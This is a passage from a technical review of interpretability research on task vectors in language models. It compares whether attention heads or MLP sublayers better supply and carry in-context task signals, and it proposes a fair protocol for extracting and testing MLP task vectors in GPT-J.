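The error matters because a linear MLP couldn't detect that two heads agree.

The method itself works well. Averaged over three models and seven benchmarks, mostly questions about images, it compares with the alternatives as follows:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 31.8% |
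| Function vector | 38.2% |
| Implicit in-context learning | 41.9% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 51.1% |
| LIVE | 51.6% |
| M²IV | 54.8% |

LIVE, an earlier method, trains one vector per layer and adds it after the MLP. The score for function vectors is unfairly low because it is an average over every injection layer, including those where the vector has no effect. On the more recent Qwen2.5-VL 7B, M²IV averages 68.6%, LIVE averages 66.8%, and putting examples in the prompt averages 65.1%.

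None of the ablations removes one of the two sets of vectors. The closest one drops the part of the training objective that pushes each dimension of the attention output to correlate with the same dimension of the MLP output. Without it, the average falls by 13 points to 41.8%, well below LIVE, so having a vector for each branch is evidently not enough on its own. Because the full objective pushes the two branches' outputs to correlate, the trained MLP vectors are poor evidence about what MLPs do differently from attention.

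A more basic problem with using these results to compare sources is that $v^m_\ell$ is not an MLP output, and nothing connects it to the MLP's weights. It differs from $v^a_\ell$ mainly in being added to the residual stream after the layer's MLP instead of before it, so $v^a_\ell$ can affect that MLP's output but $v^m_\ell$ can only affect later layers.

The method does use real MLP outputs when there are too many examples to fit in one prompt. It splits the examples into overlapping windows, averages the MLP outputs within each window, and combines these averages into a training target. With 256 examples, the average on six benchmarks rises from 58.4% to 60.3%. Giving the model the same examples over several turns of a conversation yields 54.9%. MLP outputs therefore preserve enough information from a long series of examples to be useful, though attention outputs might work just as well.

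### Inserting at the heads or after the MLP

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, argue that methods like LIVE put their vectors in the wrong place. They start from the same decomposition of attention. For one head, with $D$ for the examples and $Q$ for the query,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(D, Q) = \mathrm{Attn}(Q) + \mu\,\big(\mathrm{Attn}(D) - \mathrm{Attn}(Q)\big)$$

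where $\mu$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the examples. The second term is the shift that the examples cause. It arises inside the head, and its size depends on the query. Their method, MimIC, therefore trains a separate vector for each head and computes its strength from the query. LIVE adds a vector of fixed strength after the MLP.

Both methods used 1,000 training examples per dataset. The first two columns show accuracy on questions about images, and the third shows CIDEr, a measure of caption quality.

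| Model | Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics 9B | 32 examples in the prompt | 56.18 | 48.48 | 105.89 |
| Idefics 9B | LIVE | 53.71 | 46.05 | 112.76 |
| Idefics 9B | MimIC, fixed strength | 57.95 | 50.94 | 112.48 |
| Idefics 9B | MimIC | 59.64 | 52.05 | 114.89 |
| Idefics2 8B | 8 examples in the prompt | 66.20 | 57.68 | 122.51 |
| Idefics2 8B | LIVE | 67.60 | 54.86 | 126.04 |
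| Idefics2 8B | MimIC | 69.29 | 58.74 | 132.87 |

MimIC outperforms LIVE throughout, but the two differ in four ways: the position of the vectors, MimIC's separate vector for each head, its variable strength, and its training objective, which matches the hidden states in every layer. No run changes only the position. With fixed strength, MimIC still leads LIVE by 4 to 5 points on the questions, but its lead on captions disappears. That version keeps the separate vectors and the new objective, either of which could explain the remaining lead.

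Letting a task vector's strength vary between queries probably matters in general. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that no fixed vector can capture how the effect of examples varies from query to query. The amount of training data also matters. With 8,000 training examples, MimIC's lead over LIVE in Idefics 9B shrinks to 1.7 points on VQAv2 and 0.7 on captions, using the scores from LIVE's original paper.

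MimIC and M²IV both beat LIVE, but these results don't show which of the two is better, because LIVE's score on VQAv2 with Idefics2 is 67.60% in one paper and 71.25% in the other.

Where to insert a vector is a separate question from which component to extract it from, so even a clear advantage for inserting at the heads would not answer the second question. For MimIC, Jiang and colleagues tried matching the hidden states either after attention or after the MLP. The latter gave better results, especially with little training data. The best version therefore inserts its vectors at the heads but learns them from states that include the MLP's contribution. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) is designed around this distinction, keeping the intervention fixed while varying which hidden states supply the vector.

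Other studies of trained interventions differ on the best place to intervene. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) tried edits to bias terms, MLP layers, hidden states and attention heads, and found edits to heads the most effective. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a vector that improves mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked just as well when trained between the last layer's attention and its MLP, so its effect hardly depended on attention. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) adds its vectors to the input embeddings, before any attention or MLP layer. Training can apparently adapt a vector to many positions, so its position is a poor guide to where the model represents the task.

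### Neurons and heads in Llama 3.2

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, extracted signals from the attention and MLP sublayers of Llama 3.2 3B and put each signal back where it came from. They studied emotional tone, not tasks learned from examples, so the results bear only indirectly on task vectors.

They gave the model 480 descriptions of everyday events and told it to reply with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each event, they subtracted the average activation over the six emotions from the activation for each emotion, to remove the effect of the event itself. They then averaged these differences over all events to get a signal for each emotion, in both the MLP neurons and the head outputs. They ranked neurons by how strongly they push the residual stream toward an emotion, and heads by how much the emotion weakens without them.

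Next they removed the instruction and added the signal to only the top few neurons or heads in each layer. Using a few of either moved the residual stream strongly toward the emotion, and using more added little. Randomly chosen neurons and heads had almost no effect. Both sublayers therefore supply a usable signal, at least for emotions. We can't rank the sublayers from this experiment, because changing four heads, each with 128 output dimensions, is a much larger intervention than changing four neurons.

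Wang and colleagues also found that different emotions rely on mostly different neurons (an overlap of 0.056) but share many heads (0.454). They conclude that the MLPs contain circuits specific to each emotion, while attention provides shared pathways. If tasks worked the same way, MLP outputs might be more task-specific than attention outputs. But the contrast is partly due to each layer having far fewer heads than neurons. The researchers selected an average of ten components per sublayer. Two random selections of ten from a layer's 24 heads would share about four, whereas two random selections of ten from thousands of neurons would share almost none. Shared heads can also produce different outputs for different emotions, as the ten heads in GPT-J's function vectors do for different tasks.

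When Wang and colleagues added the signals to the selected neurons and heads together, the model expressed the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies to new events, compared with 91.22% when they added emotion directions to the whole residual stream. As in Llama 2 7B, signals from the two sublayers together worked better than the full stream, although the insertion methods differed in both cases.

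## How attention and MLPs share the work of forming and using a task vector

In Llama 2 7B, injecting attention and MLP outputs together worked better than injecting either alone, so the two sublayers probably have different roles. Several studies have tried to identify these roles by tracing the task signal from the examples to the answer.

### A complete circuit in a small transformer

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* gives the clearest account, tracing the computation in a two-layer model with an attention block and an MLP in each layer. Each task is a Markov chain, which is a table of the probabilities that one state follows another, and every training sequence comes from one of a fixed number of chains. The model can predict the next state well if it identifies the chain that produced the sequence.

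An invented example with two states, X and Y, shows why this takes all four components. A "sticky" chain repeats the current state 90% of the time, and a "flipping" chain switches to the other state 90% of the time.

| Component | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | copies the previous state to each position | "now X, before that Y" |
| First MLP | turns each pair of states into an embedding | 1 for a repeat, 0 for a change |
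| Second attention layer | averages the embeddings over the sequence | about 0.9 (sticky) or 0.1 (flipping) |
| Second MLP | combines the average with the current state | predicts the same state or the other one |

Write $e_i$ for the embedding that the first MLP computes from the pair of states ending at position $i$. The task vector $v$ is the average of these embeddings, and the second MLP turns it and the current state $s$ into a probability distribution $p$ over the next state:

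$$v = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}, \qquad p = \mathrm{MLP}_2(s, v)$$

The first MLP has to be nonlinear. A linear embedding would be a sum of one term for the previous state and one for the current state, and its average would depend only on how often X and Y occur. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so their averages would be the same.

The second MLP is necessary for a similar reason. Without a nonlinear step, the score of X as the next state would be a sum $f(\text{chain}) + g(\text{state})$. X should score high when the chain is sticky and the current state is X, or when the chain is flipping and the current state is Y, and low for the other two combinations. A sum can't produce these scores, because the two high scores would have to add up to the same total as the two low ones, since each total contains every value of $f$ and $g$ once.

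To find the circuit in the trained model, the researchers replaced the vector passing through one connection between components at a time with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They also moved the second attention layer's output from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, and the model then predicted according to the first chain. During training, the mutual information between this output and the chain's identity rose toward its maximum.

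The input to the second MLP already specifies the task, so the MLP only has to apply that task to the current state. Results from linear decoders trained on the task vectors are consistent with this. The vectors seem to encode how probable each memorized chain is, and the transition probabilities come from the weights.

In this model, the attention output is clearly the best place to extract a task vector, even though it is an average of MLP outputs. In the example, averaging the first MLP's output at the last position over many sticky sequences would also give about 0.9, the same number that the second attention layer computes. But injecting this value at the last position would hardly change the task vector, because that position is only one of perhaps 256 in the attention layer's average. It would also blur the current state, which the second MLP gets from the first MLP's output at that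 position.

The second MLP's output would be no better. It predicts X about half the time for both chains, so its average over many sequences does not distinguish them.

How many tasks such a vector can serve depends mainly on the component that uses it. The researchers built a reduced version of the circuit and measured how many chains it could handle before memorizing them stopped being an advantage. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP cut this number by a factor of ten, while adding one to the first MLP made almost no difference. The length of the task vector also had a large effect.

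The full model doesn't always learn this circuit. When it trains on more than about 94 chains, it first develops an induction head, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state and needs no task vector. If there are no more than an estimated 7,000 chains, it eventually switches to the task-vector circuit. Beyond that, the researchers expect it to keep the induction head. Large language models may well use both mechanisms, so we can't infer from the two-layer model how often they rely on a task vector.

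### What the task adds to the residual stream

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* describes the stream in similar small models, trained on dice rolls, linear regression and Markov chains. It defines the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average stream for task $k$ minus the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long context. Before the context is long enough to settle the task, the stream should be approximately

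$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ add up to one and approximate the probability of each task given the context so far. After a few rolls, for instance, the stream might contain a mixture of the vectors for two dice, and further rolls would shift the weight to one of them.

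If this formula holds, averaging over queries is harmless, because the task's contribution to the stream doesn't depend on the current token. The prediction depends on both the task and the current token, as in the example with the sticky and flipping chains, so later layers still have to combine them. The paper proves that two more transformer blocks can do this. Since a block contains both attention and an MLP, the theorem doesn't show which of them does the combining.

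The formula also has limits. For tasks outside the training data, the models use a subspace nearly orthogonal to the task vectors, provided the training tasks were diverse enough. For sequences with a hidden pattern of nested brackets, the stream has no such compact structure.

### Task vectors without MLPs

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* analyzes transformers without MLPs that solve linear regression using linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each example consists of an input $x_i$, an arrow and an output $y_i = W x_i$, with a new matrix $W$ for every prompt. The arrow starts as a vector of zeros.

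The analysis finds critical points of the training loss, where the gradient approaches zero, and reads off what the model computes there. The first layer joins each input with its output and also writes a weighted sum of the examples at every arrow:

$$z_{\text{arrow}} = \begin{bmatrix}\alpha_1 X\beta \\ \alpha_2 Y\beta\end{bmatrix}$$

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs, $\beta$ contains one weight per example, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. This sum is the task vector. It works like a single blended example, which later attention layers use as they would a real one. Trained models developed weights with the predicted structure, and injecting the vector gave results similar to those of one ordinary example.

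So a task vector can form without an MLP, and attention can also use it. Linear attention is still nonlinear in its input because it multiplies vectors at different positions together, which is how it combines the blended example with the query.

The theory proves less about language models. Its model has no MLPs, so it can't show whether MLPs would make a better vector. The proofs also restrict the form of the weights and add an extra token after the final arrow, although a wider model with two heads could do without that token. In this setup, the vectors don't improve the model's predictions, since prompts with and without arrows give the same loss. The vectors become useful only when training randomly drops tokens, because they then serve as backup copies of the examples.

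The blended example also has a cost. If $\beta$ is the only link between the original examples and the vector, the model's estimate of $W$ is

$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

up to a constant. This matrix has rank one, so $W'x$ points along $Y\beta$ whatever the query $x$ is. To keep all of $W$, the model would have to average the products $y_i x_i^\top$, which for standard normal inputs approach $W$ as the number of examples grows. Computing a product for each pair before averaging is a job for a nonlinear component, and it is much like what the first MLP does for the Markov chains. The rank-one limit may therefore say more about leaving out MLPs than about task vectors in general.

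The researchers looked for the same limit in Llama 7B using bijection tasks, in which a prompt mixes a mapping with its inverse, such as a → A and B → b. A rank-one matrix can't swap two vectors $x$ and $y$ unless $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both vectors would have to lie on the same line, so $y = cx$. Swapping twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$. The researchers took their task vectors from the residual stream, as Hendel and colleagues did.

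| Mapping | Forward, vector | Inverse, vector | Mixed, examples in the prompt | Mixed, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

For the mixed letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter, but with unpredictable capitalization. The researchers attribute the failures to the rank-one limit and the success on antonyms to the exception $y = -x$.

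But taken literally, the limit would also rule out the forward tasks. A rank-one matrix can't map 26 letters to 26 different capitals, yet Llama 7B got 91% of them right with the vector, so the model must be adding something from its own weights. The failures on mixed tasks could also come from how the vector was extracted. If it comes from a run with a lowercase query, the residual stream at the arrow may already encode "make this uppercase" instead of "switch the case", and the vector would then work for about half the queries.

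### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

In a real language model, the signal passes through more steps. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) traces it through Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model, using sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream and attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLPs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input by way of sparse features. Each feature is a direction that is active on a minority of tokens.

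They began with ordinary task vectors, which are averages of the residual stream at the arrow tokens in layer 12. An autoencoder decomposed these vectors into mostly irrelevant features, partly because an average of many states differs from the individual states it was trained on. They therefore used gradient descent to adjust the feature weights, keeping the vector effective with as few features as possible. In tests across several models, this removed 50–80% of the features and preserved the vector's effect.

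Some of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, these are most active just before a task is completed. A feature for antonyms, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually helped with a single task or a few related ones. Translations into English from different languages shared a general feature and needed a second one for the source language.

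A search for the circuit behind these features turned up a second kind, task-detection features, which are active when a task has just been completed. The two kinds occur at different positions in a prompt with examples:

| Feature type | Best layer for steering | Share of activation on arrows | Share on example outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task detection | 11 | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Task execution | 12 | 89.8% | 6.5% |

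When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, the corresponding execution features became much weaker. The link between the two was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and producing a verb's "-ing" form.

The order of events fits the other evidence. Function-vector heads also attend to the example outputs. In the language models analyzed in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, each output first attends to its own example. Two layers later, the final arrow attends to all the outputs, just before the best layer for injecting a task vector. That analysis measures only attention, so it would not detect anything the MLPs do in between.

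Both kinds of feature were found in the residual stream, which contains everything that attention and MLPs have written up to that point, so neither kind belongs to a single sublayer. The connections between them run through attention outputs and MLPs. Some attention head must carry the signal from the output tokens to the arrow token, because an MLP can't move information between positions, but an MLP could prepare the signal before the move or convert it afterwards. The paper doesn't report how much of the effect goes through attention and how much through MLPs.

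The search also covered only layers 10 to 17, partly because the method's estimates were less reliable in earlier layers. The circuit therefore omits any MLP that helps build the detection features before layer 10. Within the searched layers, a circuit of 500 nodes recovered on average 60% of the performance gap between the full model and one with no circuit.

### Do MLPs condense what attention gathers?

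*How Language Models Compress and Compare* found that attention raises the effective rank of the residual stream at a bottleneck layer and the MLP lowers it. This seems to support the view that attention gathers information and the MLP condenses it. But the paper studied how models select an answer in multiple-choice questions, without extracting or injecting any task vectors, so the result may not apply to task vectors.

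The quantity also differs from the one that matters for a task vector. It describes how the vectors at all the positions in a prompt vary together. If $p_i$ is the share of this variation along the $i$-th main direction, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If an MLP makes one of them ten times as strong and doesn't change the others, the effective rank falls to 2.2, although all four directions are still there. A lower effective rank therefore doesn't mean that the MLP at the final arrow has distilled the task from the examples.

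The bottleneck doesn't depend much on the particular task either. When the researchers replaced an instruction to select an answer with one to inspect the options, compression occurred in nearly the same layers (an overlap of 0.996, where 1 means identical). In Qwen 2.5 7B, the bottleneck comes about 11% of the way through the model, well before the layers where task vectors usually work best. The sizes of the two changes are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 1.3% to 10.6% for the increase from attention and 1.7% to 12.9% for the decrease from the MLP.

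### Training a vector and tracing its effect

To study how a model uses a task vector, it helps to have a very effective one. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* gets one by training it. The researchers add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream of a prompt without examples and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the right answer. For antonyms, this takes 240 training words. No attention head or MLP supplies the vector, so a good result can't favor either as a source.

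The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks: capital cities, capitalizing a word's first letter, antonyms, sentiment, question types, and two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. With eight examples in the prompt, the model averaged slightly under 80% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy with vectors, at layer 16 unless stated otherwise.

| Where the vector is added | Residual-stream vector | Function vector | Learned Task Vector |
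|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Fourth token | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Last five tokens | 17.97% | 31.88% | 86.43% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Last token, with examples in the prompt | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

The Learned Task Vector is trained on the right answers, so its lead over the extracted vectors doesn't mean that the model's own representations of these tasks are poor. The table does show that a vector trained for a particular place in the model can work there even when the extracted vectors fail.

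The researchers then asked which later components pass on the vector's effect. With $\theta$ added at the last token, each later head's output there gains a term proportional to $W_O W_V \theta$, which is the vector after it has passed through the head's two matrices. They added up these terms over all later heads,

$$\theta_{\text{heads}} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} W_O W_V\,\theta$$

scaled the sum to the length of $\theta$, and injected it at the original layer in place of $\theta$. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored much of the improvement. It also worked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Yi 34B, but it was ineffective in the other three models.

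A second test gave more consistent results. The researchers ranked the later heads by their estimated influence on the right answer and set the top 10% to zero. In every model, this hurt performance far more than removing the same number of random heads. Many of the important heads come right after the injection layer and attend mostly to the last few tokens, where the vector is. They seem to transform the vector locally rather than fetch the task from the examples.

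### The evidence about MLPs as readers

For the MLPs, the researchers ran a version of the first test. They put $\theta$ through every later MLP, added up the outputs and injected the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\theta)$$

This recovered far less of the improvement than the heads did, and adding it to $\theta_{\text{heads}}$ brought no further gain. They conclude that the remaining gap comes from nonlinearities and side effects of the injection, not from the MLPs.

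The test is unfair to MLPs, however. For a head with fixed attention weights, the contribution of $\theta$ is the same whatever else is in the stream. An MLP's response to the vector depends on the rest of the stream $h$, so the quantity to measure is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h + \theta) - \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

If the query supplies $a = 0.6$ and the task vector supplies $b = 0.6$, the earlier neuron that computes $5 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ outputs 0 for either input alone and 1.0 for both together. The published test would measure zero contribution from this neuron, even though it combines the task with the query. The second MLP in the two-layer transformer could fail the test for the same reason.

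The test for heads doesn't exclude the MLPs either. When $\theta_{\text{heads}}$ enters the stream at layer 16, all the later MLPs still run and can respond to it. The ablations removed only heads, so they don't show the effect of removing the MLPs that respond most strongly. The results are good evidence that later heads matter, but they only weakly support the claim that later MLPs don't.

### How linear is the effect?

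*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* also reports that a task vector's effect propagates mostly linearly to the end of the model. If so, MLPs might contribute little, since their nonlinearity is what distinguishes them from attention.

The researchers tested this on sentiment classification. They added random noise to a Learned Task Vector many times and fitted a single matrix $W$ that uses the noisy vector to predict the change in the final stream. They then used $W$ to build a new vector that should raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, the new vector worked about as well as the original.

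The matrix, which can be split into a rotation and a stretch, also shows how the effect changes with depth. It rotates vectors injected in early layers a long way, toward the labels, but mostly stretches those injected in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this shift happens at layers 18 to 20. Early vectors decode to irrelevant tokens before the rotation and to task-related tokens after it.

Sentiment is an easy case for a linear account, because the same push toward two labels helps with every review. The choice between the labels can come from the review itself. For capitals or antonyms, the vector has to have a different effect for each query. This is possible even if the effect is linear in the vector:

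$$\Delta h_{\text{final}} \approx J(h)\,\theta$$

Here $J(h)$ is a matrix that depends on the query through the stream $h$. Doubling $\theta$ doubles the effect, but Peru and Kenya can still lead to different answers. A single fitted matrix captures roughly the average of $J(h)$ over the prompts and omits how it varies with the query. Todd and colleagues argue that a model must combine an antonym vector with the query nonlinearly. The result is compatible with their argument, and an MLP could still do the combining.

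### A vector's strength depends on what reads it

Function vectors lose most of their effect when researchers inject them about two-thirds of the way through a model. Later injection leaves fewer components to act on the vector, but the vector itself is the same at every layer, so its content can't explain the loss. Learned Task Vectors trained for late layers do have some effect there, and they decode directly to task-related tokens, as expected when few layers remain to transform them.

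A task vector can also be effective simply because it produces the labels a task uses. A Learned Task Vector for one of the two sentence-inference tasks scored 46% on the other, which uses the same two labels, "true" and "false", but only 0% to 1.3% on the remaining tasks. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the vector probably transferred only the choice of labels.

A strong result for a head-based vector can therefore depend on MLPs. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues injected the function vector at layer 9, so all the later MLPs could process it. Without a mediation test, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given component, the accuracy doesn't show how much those MLPs contributed.

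An MLP task vector, by contrast, can look weak even though it contains the task information. Each attention head in GPT-J reads the residual stream through a 256-dimensional projection, so an MLP output might encode the task in directions that the next few heads barely detect. A later MLP could still use this information because it reads all 4,096 dimensions. If the vector is injected too late for any such MLP to follow, it will look weak.

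## How to extract an MLP task vector and compare it fairly

The 3.3-point lead of the MLP vectors in Llama 2 7B may come from the trained scalars, and Li and colleagues didn't select the best heads or neurons for either kind of vector. A fairer experiment can take most of its steps from existing research, which averages activations, shuffles the answers in prompts, ranks components by AIE, and freezes MLPs to see what depends on them, although mostly to study attention heads or factual recall. Applying these steps to MLP task vectors is this report's proposal, as are the rules below for dividing MLPs into units and interpreting the results. The example uses GPT-J because its function vectors are well documented.

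### Four ways to extract the vector

The simplest MLP task vector is an average. As Todd and colleagues did for heads, run the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts for task $t$, each with ten examples, and average each MLP's output at the last token:

$$\bar m^{\,t}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} m_{\ell}(p)$$

At that token, an MLP also responds to features unrelated to the task, such as the question format. Suppose its average output has 5 units along a direction that reflects the format and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction that represents the task. This average is about 5.1 units long. If a researcher scales it to length 1 for a comparison, its component in the task direction is only about 0.2.

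Subtracting the average output under shuffled answers removes most of the format:

$$d^{\,t}_{\ell} = \bar m^{\,t}_{\ell} - \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} m_{\ell}(\tilde p)$$

The shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ should contain the same words as the originals, so that only the pairing differs. In GPT-J's first block, the MLP's output at the last token doesn't depend on the examples, so the difference is exactly zero, however long the average vector is. This matters because the first MLP can have a large effect for reasons unrelated to the task, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) note about GPT-2 in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

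*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a baseline to rank attention heads, measuring how far each head's output on a task differs from its average over a corpus, but it builds the task vector from the raw outputs. Subtracting a shuffled-answer baseline may remove some task information, because shuffled answers don't hide the task completely. Subtracting the average over other tasks is a useful alternative. Whichever baseline a researcher chooses for the MLP outputs, they should apply the same subtraction to the attention head outputs.

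A third method selects the best units. A unit $g$ can be a whole MLP or a group of its neurons. Replace the unit's output in shuffled prompts with its task average $\bar m^{\,t}_{\ell g}$ and calculate the AIE just as for a head:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(m_{\ell g}) = \frac{1}{Tn}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(\tilde p_{t,i} \mid m_{\ell g} := \bar m^{\,t}_{\ell g})[y] - f(\tilde p_{t,i})[y]\Big)$$

The vector is the sum over the set $\mathcal M$ of units with the highest scores:

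$$u_t = \sum_{(\ell, g) \in \mathcal M} d^{\,t}_{\ell g}$$

The sum uses the differences because replacing an output with its task average changes the residual stream by exactly that difference, on average over the shuffled prompts.

The last method gives every unit a trained weight $\psi_{\ell g}$, in the same way as the Learnable Task Vector of Saglam and colleagues, and injects a separate vector at each layer:

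$$u^{\,t}_{\ell} = \sum_{g} \psi_{\ell g}\, d^{\,t}_{\ell g}$$

The training procedure and the loss are the same as for heads.

### Making the units comparable

GPT-J has 448 heads but only 28 MLPs. Ten heads are about 2% of all heads, while ten MLPs would be more than a third of all MLPs. One remedy is to divide each MLP's 16,384 neurons into 16 groups of 1,024, which gives 448 units. If $n_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, group $g$ writes

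$$m_{\ell g} = \sum_{i \in g} n_i v_i$$

The outputs of the 16 groups add up to the MLP's output, apart from the bias $b_2$. The bias is the same in every run, so it cancels in $d^{\,t}_\ell$.

| Unit in GPT-J | Number of units | Output dimensions, at most | Weights per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 448 | 256 | 4.2 million |
| Group of 256 neurons | 1,792 | 256 | 2.1 million |
| Group of 1,024 neurons | 448 | 1,024 | 8.4 million |
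| All heads in a block | 28 | 4,096 | 67 million |
| Whole MLP | 28 | 4,096 | 134 million |

No way of grouping MLP neurons matches attention heads in every respect. Groups of 1,024 neurons give as many groups as there are heads, but each group can write in four times as many dimensions as a head. Groups of 256 match a head's dimensions, but there are four times as many groups to choose from. If the MLP vector does better than the head vector with both group sizes, the size of the units is unlikely to be the reason.

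Grouping the neurons is harder. Training shapes each head as a unit, while a group of neurons is arbitrary. Suppose 160 neurons in one MLP matter for a task. Dividing the MLP randomly into 16 groups puts about ten of them in each, so no single group has much effect on the task. Sorting the neurons by importance first would put all 160 in one group.

Sorting requires a score for each of GPT-J's 458,752 neurons. With 18 tasks and 25 prompts per task, patching them one by one would take about 206 million runs, compared with about 200,000 for the 448 groups. A gradient gives a cheap approximation:

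$$\mathrm{score}_i \approx (\bar n_i - n_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial n_i}$$

Here $\bar n_i$ is the neuron's task average, $n_i$ is its activation in the shuffled prompt, and $y$ is the measure of success. Sorting gives the MLPs an extra round of selection, so to keep the comparison fair, one can sort the heads' 114,688 internal dimensions in the same way, before $W_O$ expands them to full length.

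The best plan is probably to run three comparisons: all the heads in each block against the whole MLP, single heads against random groups of neurons, and sorted dimensions against sorted neurons. Repeating the second comparison with several random groupings would show how much the result depends on how the neurons are grouped.

### Matching strength, layer and tuning

A vector may work better simply because it is longer. Scaling the MLP vector to the length of the function vector $v_t$ removes this advantage:

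$$u'_t = \frac{\lVert v_t \rVert}{\lVert u_t \rVert}\, u_t$$

Comparing the vectors at equal length can still be unfair, because the best length may differ between the two sources. A vector that is too long also weakens the query's influence. If a vector is as long as the residual stream and perpendicular to it, adding it makes the stream about 1.41 times as long, and layer normalization then shrinks the stream's existing contents to 71% of their size. So it makes sense to report accuracy both at equal length and at each vector's best length. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) already tunes both the strength and the number of heads when comparing two kinds of head-based vector.

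Layer 9 works well for injecting function vectors in GPT-J, but using it for both head and MLP vectors could favor the heads. Testing every injection layer and plotting a curve for each type of vector avoids this. An MLP vector that includes outputs from late layers may also push the model toward particular answers, so one version of the experiment should use only heads and MLPs from blocks up to the injection layer.

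For trained vectors, both sources should have the same number of weights (448 each in GPT-J), the same training prompts, the same number of training steps and the same number of tuning attempts. With 120 queries and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the best of 20 equally good settings with independent errors will look about 8 points better than it is. Choosing settings on one set of queries and reporting accuracy on another removes this bias, but it doesn't make up for giving one source only one tuning attempt.

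### Does the MLP supply the task or pass it on?

Even a high AIE doesn't show that task information originates in an MLP. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. This test therefore detects only the neuron, even though the neuron depends on the head.

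The AIE has the same bias, because an MLP output from a good prompt already reflects all the good inputs that came before it. It helps to run the experiment in reverse, starting with a prompt that has correct examples, replacing one unit's output with its average under shuffled answers, and measuring how much worse the model does. In the imaginary circuit, this finds both the head and the neuron.

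The two directions can produce very different rankings. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared them across all the heads in GPT-2 medium on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The rank correlation was only 0.15.

Patching the function vector's heads into a shuffled prompt twice shows how much the heads rely on later MLPs. In the first run, the MLPs compute their outputs normally. The second run freezes every MLP output at the last token at its value from the unpatched run. Freezing that one position is enough because a patch at the last token can't change any earlier position.

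Suppose the right answer's probability rises by 0.40 with free MLPs and by 0.10 with frozen ones. The share of the effect that passes through MLPs is then

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.40} = 75\%$$

This doesn't mean that MLP outputs alone would produce 75% of the effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a total effect has three parts: a direct effect, an indirect effect through the frozen components, and an interaction between the two. Separating them takes one more run, in which the heads keep their shuffled outputs and the MLPs get the outputs they had in the free run. Here is how the four runs might turn out, with invented numbers:

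| Heads | MLPs | Probability of the right answer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled | shuffled | 0.20 | – |
| patched | free | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| patched | frozen | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| shuffled | set to their outputs from the free run | 0.30 | 0.10 |

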